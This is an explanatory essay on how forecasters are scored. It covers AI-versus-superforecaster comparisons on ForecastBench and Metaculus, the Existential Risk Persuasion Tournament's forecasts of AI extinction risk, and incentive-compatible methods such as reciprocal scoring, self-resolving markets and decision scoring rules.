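Scoring against the crowd removes luck when the crowd is right. If the true probability and the market price are both 70%, a forecaster who says 90% loses 0.04 on every question. If outcomes decide the score instead, that gap takes about 84 questions to show. Scoring against the crowd works badly only where a forecaster knows something the crowd doesn't, but that is also where a new forecaster is most useful.

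The rule seems to have affected a fair share of the early results. The 2025 leaderboard for people and models counted 76 market questions. More than a year later, only 57 from the superforecasters' round had resolved, so the leaderboard had probably scored at least 19 of the 76 against the crowd. In August 2026, Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from their 57 resolved questions alone, so the institute may since have dropped the rule.

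Excluding questions that are still open creates a different bias, also seen in the backtest question about civil war in Sudan. Long-range questions that resolve early mostly resolve yes, so scoring only resolved questions favors forecasters who lean toward yes.

### Likely parity in July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

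The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't demonstrate it either, because a real gap can also produce a high p-value when few questions have resolved.

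On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly test the ability to look up figures and work out how often similar things have happened. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by July.

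The superforecasters, however, had last taken part in 2024. Dominus counts 39 of them, who each forecast once, on 21 July that year. Cassi's system answered none of the same questions, so the comparison is between how much each beat the market price on its own set. In Dominus's August figures, the superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). The two intervals largely overlap. The comparison also assumes that prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If AI traders have since made prices more accurate, beating them by the same margin has become harder.

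The institute similarly cautions that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it yet.

Even the human score on the leaderboard changes, although the forecasts behind it stay the same. To convert an adjusted score to the Brier Index, the institute first adds the average difficulty of the whole pool of market questions. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026, and the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that people were still ahead.

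### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial reason to dispute these results, but some of its objections are sound. In April, it objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that people were citing the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity while superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it argued that a snapshot from 2024 can't represent people who normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Earlier randomized trials had found that teams outperform individuals.

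ForecastBench partly makes up for this by using the superforecasters' median forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results objected that the benchmark compares a single model with this median, which is usually more accurate than any one forecaster. The median doesn't replace discussion or updating, but it gives the human side one benefit of having many forecasters. Cassi also combines several models, so its comparison with the superforecasters is between two groups.

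Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test the judgement the institute says they do. A sports database can settle the question about Messi and Ronaldo, and a climate record can settle whether July 2026 was the warmest July ever. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes a related complaint about questions on the ratings of professional chess players. A leaderboard can still rank forecasters correctly on such questions, but it gives less information about how well they would forecast the course of a diplomatic crisis.

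As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers fewer than twenty decisions, many of them nearly certain by the day of the meeting.

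### How much of the score comes from the price

An earlier post by the institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't address this. In August, Dominus asked what a forecaster would score by copying the prices.

Of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, some of which would look significant by chance.

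Forecasters saw a price from ten days before the due date, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. A system could therefore match the price in its prompt and still count as losing. A separate comparison uses the older price. Copying it would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored that or less. Most entrants would have done at least as well by repeating the price they were given, although this count includes no test of significance.

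Cassi and the superforecasters come closest to beating the newer price. Taken alone, their leads have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but neither is significant after the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's comparison group from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard, so luck may have contributed more to its result. Still, copying alone is a poor explanation for Cassi's 76.6, since even the newer price would have earned only 72.3.

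The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. On market questions, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always forecasting 50%. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found something similar when they gave six models only the question from resolved Polymarket markets, with no price or search. On events from after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the share of those questions that resolved yes would have scored about 0.216. Models that can search should do better, and newer models may too.

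The superforecasters also had the market prices, and one wrote that the price of 36% was "about right". When Dominus asked about the choice of comparison price, the institute replied that the newer price is appropriate because systems on the main leaderboard can use tools. In earlier work, the institute had itself reported the advantage of seeing prices, and Dominus's complaint is mainly about how other people use the results.

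Trading directly tests whether a forecaster knows more than the market price, because copying the price earns nothing. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the AI company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the betting site Kalshi, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But traders can pick the few questions where they think the price is wrong, while ForecastBench scores forecasters on all its questions. Newspapers are also much more likely to cover successful traders than unsuccessful ones.

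### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation from 2024 by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its seasonal Metaculus Cup has new questions every week, and the edition described by Metaculus (2026) had $5,000 in prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%.

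A bot won the Cup on 5 September, the first time an AI had done so. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also lists two AIs in the top places. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

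Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of its professional forecasters, the Pros, and a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros were ahead.

| Season | Bot team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
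| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it isn't evidence that either team was better. Good Judgment's statement in July that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin" fits the 2025 results but not those from spring 2026. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still outscored every bot. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

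These results support the institute's finding of rough parity without relying on forecasts from 2024. They apply to questions that resolve within a few months and provide little evidence about questions that will take decades to resolve.

### Ambiguous, disputed and annulled questions

All of these rankings depend on the platforms' decisions about what happened. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for deciding its answer. When the criteria don't fit what happened, Metaculus can declare the question ambiguous or annul it.

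Li and colleagues argue that betting for money reduces the problem, because Polymarket has to write precise criteria and filter out unclear questions before it can pay anyone. Astral Codex Ten warns that traders look for criteria that differ from the common-sense meaning of a question. Both can be right, because precise criteria can make it clear who won a bet and still not match what readers thought the question meant. In rare cases, traders have also tampered with the source of the answer by threatening journalists over information that would make the traders lose their bets.

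In the same essay, Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system said 7%, Preseen's said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. For instance, the number of colds might halve while the number of people who catch one each year does not. If a forecaster thinks 5% is right under one reading and 10% under the other, and thinks the organisers are equally likely to use either, her best forecast is 7.5%, which reflects her uncertainty about the organisers' choice as well as about colds.

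Annulling disputed questions spares forecasters this guesswork, but it leaves mostly clear cases in the record, so forecasters may look more accurate than they would if disputed questions counted. It is hard to tell how often ForecastBench's market questions are annulled. Of the superforecasters' 90 market questions, 33 had no resolution after two years, and Dominus's figures do not separate those still open from any that the platforms had annulled.

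## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: forecasts for 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some questions would resolve within two or three years. Others asked how likely AI, nuclear war or a pandemic was to wipe out humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Few of the participants will be alive in 2100 to be scored on their forecasts, so the organisers needed another way to encourage careful and honest answers.

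### Who took part and what they forecast

Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. In the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction.

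For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of others' forecasts because they could check them immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a bonus for people who combined accurate predictions of this type with persuasive explanations. The money did not depend directly on the long-run forecasts, so the organisers had to trust participants to report honestly what they had come to believe from their research.

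The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction includes anything that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts in the last row specialised in AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

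For 2050, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.03%.

Participants with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people on remote islands, and doubted that current methods would produce an AI powerful enough to do it. Those with high forecasts pointed to how fast AI had been improving. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call this their most puzzling scientific result, because participants had exchanged millions of words and stood to earn money by persuading each other.

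The groups disagreed about more than the speed of AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, they estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

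The experts' median may not represent experts in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which prioritizes reducing extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

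### Nobody collects a score after extinction

Suppose the organisers had simply promised to pay everyone by Brier score in 2100. A forecaster who believes that extinction has probability p and reports q loses q² if humanity survives. If it doesn't, nobody is left to score her or to pay her. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = 0 whatever she believes. This is the extreme case of the rule for unanswered questions, in which a "yes" never enters the record. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, because the infinite penalty for saying 0% would fall due only when there was no one to pay it.

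Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 9% chance, and that if it happens there is only an even chance that the tournament's records and prize fund survive. Her best report is

0.09 × 0.5 / (0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91) = 4.7%.

Even if forecasts could be scored after an extinction, the outcome of one question would be weak evidence of who was right. Suppose the true chance of extinction from AI is 3%. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 3% receives a squared-error penalty of 0.0009, while one who said 0.38% receives almost none and appears slightly better. The expected advantage of the 3% forecast would reach two standard errors only after about 680 independent questions of this kind.

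### How delay changes the best report

Delay affects forecasts about ordinary events too, because people usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Write d for the value today of one point received on the scoring date. If the organisers score every outcome on the same date, the forecaster's expected loss is

d[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The factor d multiplies the whole reward, so the best report is still q = p, but the expected loss from misreporting falls from (q − p)² to d(q − p)². If a forecaster in 2022 values a reward 5% less for each year of waiting, d is about 0.24 for a payment in 2050 and about 0.02 for one in 2100. She still has no reason to lie, but a prize paid in 2100 feels about 98% smaller to her, which leaves her little reason to research pandemics before forecasting.

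A different problem arises if "yes" and "no" have different scoring dates. When the question is whether something will happen by 2050, a "yes" can resolve in 2030, but a "no" must wait until the deadline. Let d₁ be the discount weight on a score after "yes" and d₀ the weight after "no". The expected loss is now

pd₁(1 − q)² + (1 − p)d₀q².

This is the loss for questions that may go unanswered, with discount weights in place of the chances of resolution, so the best report has the same form:

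q = pd₁ / (pd₁ + (1 − p)d₀).

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and the discount weights are 0.9 if it happens and 0.6 if it doesn't, she minimizes her expected discounted loss by reporting 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. She reports more than she believes because she would receive a bad score sooner if the event happened. Her expected discounted loss is 0.164 if she reports 39% and 0.170 if she reports 30%.

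The organisers can remove this bias by holding every score until the deadline, which makes d₁ and d₀ equal, but a distant prize is a weak incentive. They could instead increase late scores to offset the delay, but they would need to know how much each forecaster discounts the future. Neither remedy helps with extinction, because the weight on "yes" is zero.

People may also forecast differently when nobody will check their work for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, cite earlier evidence that delayed feedback leads forecasters to make bolder forecasts that rely more on theory. The tournament fits this pattern, since the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

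### Reciprocal scoring: predicting another panel

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed scoring forecasters against each other instead of waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into separate panels and pay each person for coming close to the other panel's median forecast. They know that median as soon as everyone has reported, so they can score a forecast about 2100 within days. The method is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their reports compare with those of others.

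If the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median, a forecaster's best report is the median she expects. Reporting her own best estimate is therefore optimal if she expects the other panel's median, on average, to match it. If she believes the risk is 5% but expects the others to say 1%, she should report 1%.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example to show what can go wrong when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can guess zero, find 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these numbers wins if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect their own to lead to her answer,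 they can win only by doing it too.

A forecaster might also discover something that the other team missed, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous or scoring people against several other teams.

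The paper also contains a mathematical model in which everyone reports honestly and a larger prize makes them work harder. The model assumes forecasters consider every answer equally likely before they do any research. If they instead share a starting estimate, they may no longer report honestly. Suppose they all start from a published figure of 100 million deaths and give it the same weight as their own research. One forecaster finds evidence for 200 million, so she believes 150 million. She expects the others' research to average 150 million as well, but they will each average their own findings with the published figure, so she expects their forecasts to centre on 125 million. If only the prize matters to her, she reports 125 million instead of the 150 million she believes.

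But the others can reason in the same way, and if they do, she should expect a median of 112.5 million. The process stops only when everyone reports 100 million, the figure they all knew at the start. Caring about the truth for its own sake keeps reports from falling all the way to 100 million. If everyone cares equally about the truth and the prize, she reports 133 million, but if the prize matters nine times as much, she reports 109 million. Raising the prize may encourage more research while making people less willing to report what they find. The organisers gave participants material on AI that listed seven earlier risk estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which participants could also have used as a shared starting point.

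### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters under a Brier-style rule. In the second, they would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group was a control, with prizes awarded by lottery. Another 17 superforecasters forecast under the same accuracy rule as the first group.

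The table shows each group's median standardized error, where lower numbers are more accurate. The first measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses all five points of the range they gave.

| Group | Middle estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

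On middle estimates, the groups rewarded by outcomes and by reciprocal scoring were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group, which had no reward for accuracy. On the full range, the group rewarded by outcomes did significantly better than the reciprocal scoring group (p = 0.03). Participants had links to past data for every question and forecast only a few weeks ahead, so the experiment supports the claim that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder more strongly than the claim that it works for unprecedented events.

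The second study, in August 2020, used questions that can never be resolved. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved that year. Later research supported their view that bans on large gatherings did comparatively little, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

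The forecasters also predicted total deaths without a new policy, and those predictions could be checked against actual deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for making the same mistake as the other panel. The errors in the death forecasts show why agreement between the teams can't establish that the policy rankings were right, though they don't prove the rankings were wrong.

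In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Some said they expected the other team to be biased or to lack information they had found. Seven respondents had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate.

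The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the same weakness. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks of extinction, but this may not be a reason to trust the lower figures more. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know each other's opinions well.

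### Self-resolving markets: waiting for a better-informed forecaster

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to remove the incentive to lean towards a shared starting estimate. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report, r, then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who moved the probability from m to q receives

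r log(q/m) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, with r in place of the outcome. If she moves the probability from 10% to 20%, she gains about 0.13 if the final report is 30% and loses about 0.04 if it is 10%. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster does best by reporting her true belief because she cannot expect a better-informed person who starts from her evidence to give a higher or lower probability on average. Suppose she believes 20%. She might think there is a one-third chance that later evidence will raise the final report to 50% and a two-thirds chance that it will lower it to 5%. Under this formula, her best report is the average final report she expects, which is still 20%.

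Her own report can mislead the person who closes the market. Suppose the later forecasters know nothing new, so they believe and repeat whatever she reports. She then scores 0.04 if she honestly moves the probability from 10% to 20%, but 2.3 if she claims 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by scoring a forecaster only if enough people with independent information report after her.

Independence here means that, given the true answer, knowing one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict another's. The forecasters must also start from the same prior, reason correctly, and expect everyone else to be honest. Under these conditions, enough later reports push the final probability close to 0 or 100%, where one misleading report has little effect. If someone reports 40% instead of 20%, a final probability that would have been 50% rises to 73%, while one that would have been 99.9% rises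 only to 99.96%.

This makes the method a poor fit for forecasts about 2100. It might work for judging whether a past policy saved lives, because many people could hold separate pieces of evidence that together nearly settle the question. But today's evidence can't settle whether humanity will survive the century, however many people report. Forecasters who have read the same few books also don't have independent evidence. If those books share an error, each report looks like new confirmation to the next person, and the market can become confident in the wrong answer even though everyone is honest.

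The market's advantage over reciprocal scoring is that it pays nothing for lazy agreement. If everyone repeats the first number, no report improves on the one before it, so every scored payment is zero. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies the design as sequential peer prediction and calls "market" a misnomer, because participants trade only with the organisers' software.

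The review also distinguishes it from an ordinary market that settles on its own closing price, which the review describes as a bubble with no underlying value. In one case it discusses, researchers settled a market on scientific replications at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected payment based on the replications, so the market's accuracy doesn't show how people would trade if they knew from the start that payment would depend only on prices.

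### Consistency checks

Organisers can also test whether a person's forecasts are consistent. For example, a bill can't be more likely to pass by June than by December. Conditional forecasts can be checked in the same way. If someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and that extinction by 2100 would be 10% likely if it did, her overall forecast for extinction by 2100 must be at least 5%.

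Such checks can reveal an avoidable loss before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2100. The table compares her total Brier loss on the two questions with the total from reporting 25% for both.

| What happens | 30% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Event by 2050 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Event between 2050 and 2100 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
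| No event by 2100 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The consistent pair is better in every case, so the organisers can tell her today that she should change something. Karger and colleagues used a basic check of this kind in their first study to exclude 72 people who gave logically impossible ranges on at least two questions. A participant in the 2022 tournament recalled similar mistakes there, including probabilities for 2030 that were higher than those for 2050.

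Another check is whether people give the same estimate for a risk when they express it as a percentage and as odds. In a public survey alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The examples shown with the questions may have contributed to the difference. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the topic.

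Consistency checks reward honesty only if a forecaster's real beliefs are consistent and reporting them is easier than inventing a consistent set. The second condition is easy to violate, since someone who answers 0% to every extinction question passes every check. A group whose members all hold the same mistaken view also passes.

### What the questions resolved by mid-2025 showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring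 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited both formulas. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no advantage over continuing the trend.

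The groups tied overall, but not on the AI questions. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
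| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four events, so they are not independent. Multiplying their ratios as if they were would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. The actual evidence is much weaker, perhaps little stronger than the ratio from a single row, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

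The experts may have done well on AI partly because they tend to expect fast technological progress in general. On climate technology, the same tendency made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

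These results provide little evidence about which group is right about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. The 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck among people who were similarly accurate, or skill at short-run forecasting may not transfer to long-run questions. Assuming that things will stay much the same works well over two years, but the two groups disagree about whether they will stay the same until 2100. The AI results suggest that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress. They don't show how dangerous advanced AI would be, and the two groups' estimates still differed sixfold when both assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

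The next group of questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

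## Choosing between plans on conditional forecasts

Someone choosing between plans needs to know what would happen under each. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated action occurs, such as the chance that a server migration finishes on time if the company spreads it over six weekends. Suppose an expert makes one such forecast for each plan, and the principal (the person who has to decide) carries out the plan with the highest forecast chance of success. Only the forecast for that plan can be scored. The others are like annulled questions, except that the expert's own forecasts determine which ones are annulled.

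### Talking down the better plan

Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. The expert knows this, and the principal will use the Brier score to grade her forecast for whichever plan goes ahead.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan carried out | Expected Brier loss | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0% | 10% | B | 0.09 | 10% |

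The forecaster cuts her expected loss by almost two thirds by calling plan A hopeless, and nobody will ever test the claim. Even after a hundred such decisions, she would look perfectly calibrated, because about ten of the plans she rated at 10% would have succeeded. The principal would have had those ten successes instead of fifty.

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty still holds for each plan by itself. But even an honest forecast has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is smallest when a plan is nearly certain to succeed or fail, and here the expert can influence which p she faces. If plan A had a 95% chance of success, she would do best by being honest, because her expected loss would be only about 0.05. The conflict arises when the best plan is less predictable than a worse one.

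### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm described this conflict in 2010 with an example in which one plan has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the expert's average penalty is 0.69 if she is honest and 0.56 if she steers the principal to the worse plan. Whether a better scoring rule can remove the conflict depends on how much honesty the principal wants.

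If the principal's choice follows deterministically from the forecasts, no scoring rule can make honesty about every plan the expert's only best policy. Suppose two experts agree about plan A but disagree about plan B, and a certain set of forecasts leads the principal to choose A. Either expert would expect the same score from submitting those forecasts, because only A's outcome is observed and they agree about A. The experts therefore can't each have a different best report, which strict propriety would require.

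A principal might settle for less. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule quasi-strictly proper if lying never beats honesty and any lie about the plan that goes ahead costs the expert something. Othman and Sandholm found such a rule for a principal who always picks the plan with the highest chance of success. It amounts to the Brier score plus a bonus of one point if the plan succeeds. If the plan's true chance is p and the expert reports q, her expected score is

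p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

She still does best by reporting q = p for the plan that goes ahead, but an honest report now scores p², which is higher for better plans. She scores 0.25 with plan A and only 0.01 with plan B.

The bonus works because the principal has said which outcome counts as success. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result as showing that no symmetric rule can be quasi-strictly proper for a principal who always takes the best-looking plan. A symmetric rule, such as the ordinary Brier or logarithmic score, treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without first deciding what each outcome is worth.

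Even the bonus fails in a decision market, where forecasters revise a shared set of conditional forecasts one after another and each earns the improvement in score over the previous version. The bonus raises the scores of the old and new forecasts equally, so it cancels out. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

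If she says so, the company invests in wind. She hasn't improved the wind forecast, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar and she earns (2/3 − 1/3)², or 0.11 on the scale used here, for correcting the solar forecast. She is rewarded for accurately predicting the results of a bad investment that her lie caused.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

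Chen and colleagues restore the expert's incentive to be fully honest by having the principal draw a plan at random. After seeing the forecasts, the principal sets each plan's chance of being drawn, which can be small but not zero. The principal then divides the expert's score on the drawn plan by that chance.

Suppose the principal has a 95% chance of testing the better-looking plan and a 5% chance of testing the other. A loss on the 5% plan is multiplied by 1/0.05 = 20, and a loss on the 95% plan by about 1.05. If the expert is honest, plan B adds 0.05 × 20 × 0.09 = 0.09 to her expected loss. The 0.05 and the 20 cancel, so she expects the same loss from B as if the principal were certain to test it. Plan A likewise adds 0.25, for a total of 0.34.

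If she calls plan A hopeless, A becomes the 5% plan. It succeeds half the time, and each success adds a full point to her loss, so its average loss is now 0.50. It contributes 0.05 × 20 × 0.50 = 0.50, and her total rises to 0.59. Steering the choice no longer helps her, since both forecasts count in full whichever plan is the favourite.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the less likely ones count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

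The drawback is that the principal sometimes has to carry out a plan that looks bad. In the example this lowers the overall chance of success only slightly, from 50% to 48%. But if plan B might bankrupt the company, even a 5% chance of picking it is too much. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't avoid this, because strict propriety requires every plan to have some chance of being picked. That chance can be tiny, but then the payments vary widely. When B has a 5% chance of being picked, an honest expert who gave it a 10% chance of success loses 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 points in the one case in 200 in which the principal picks B and it succeeds. Lowering the chance of picking B to 0.5% multiplies the loss by 200 instead of 20.

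Those swings are a practical problem for anyone who pays forecasters. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that moves the risk from the market's creator to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market by trading contracts instead of submitting forecasts. The expected payment is the same either way, though the actual payments may be spread differently. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses simulations to study whether learning programs rewarded in this way could pool their private information and make good choices over repeated rounds.

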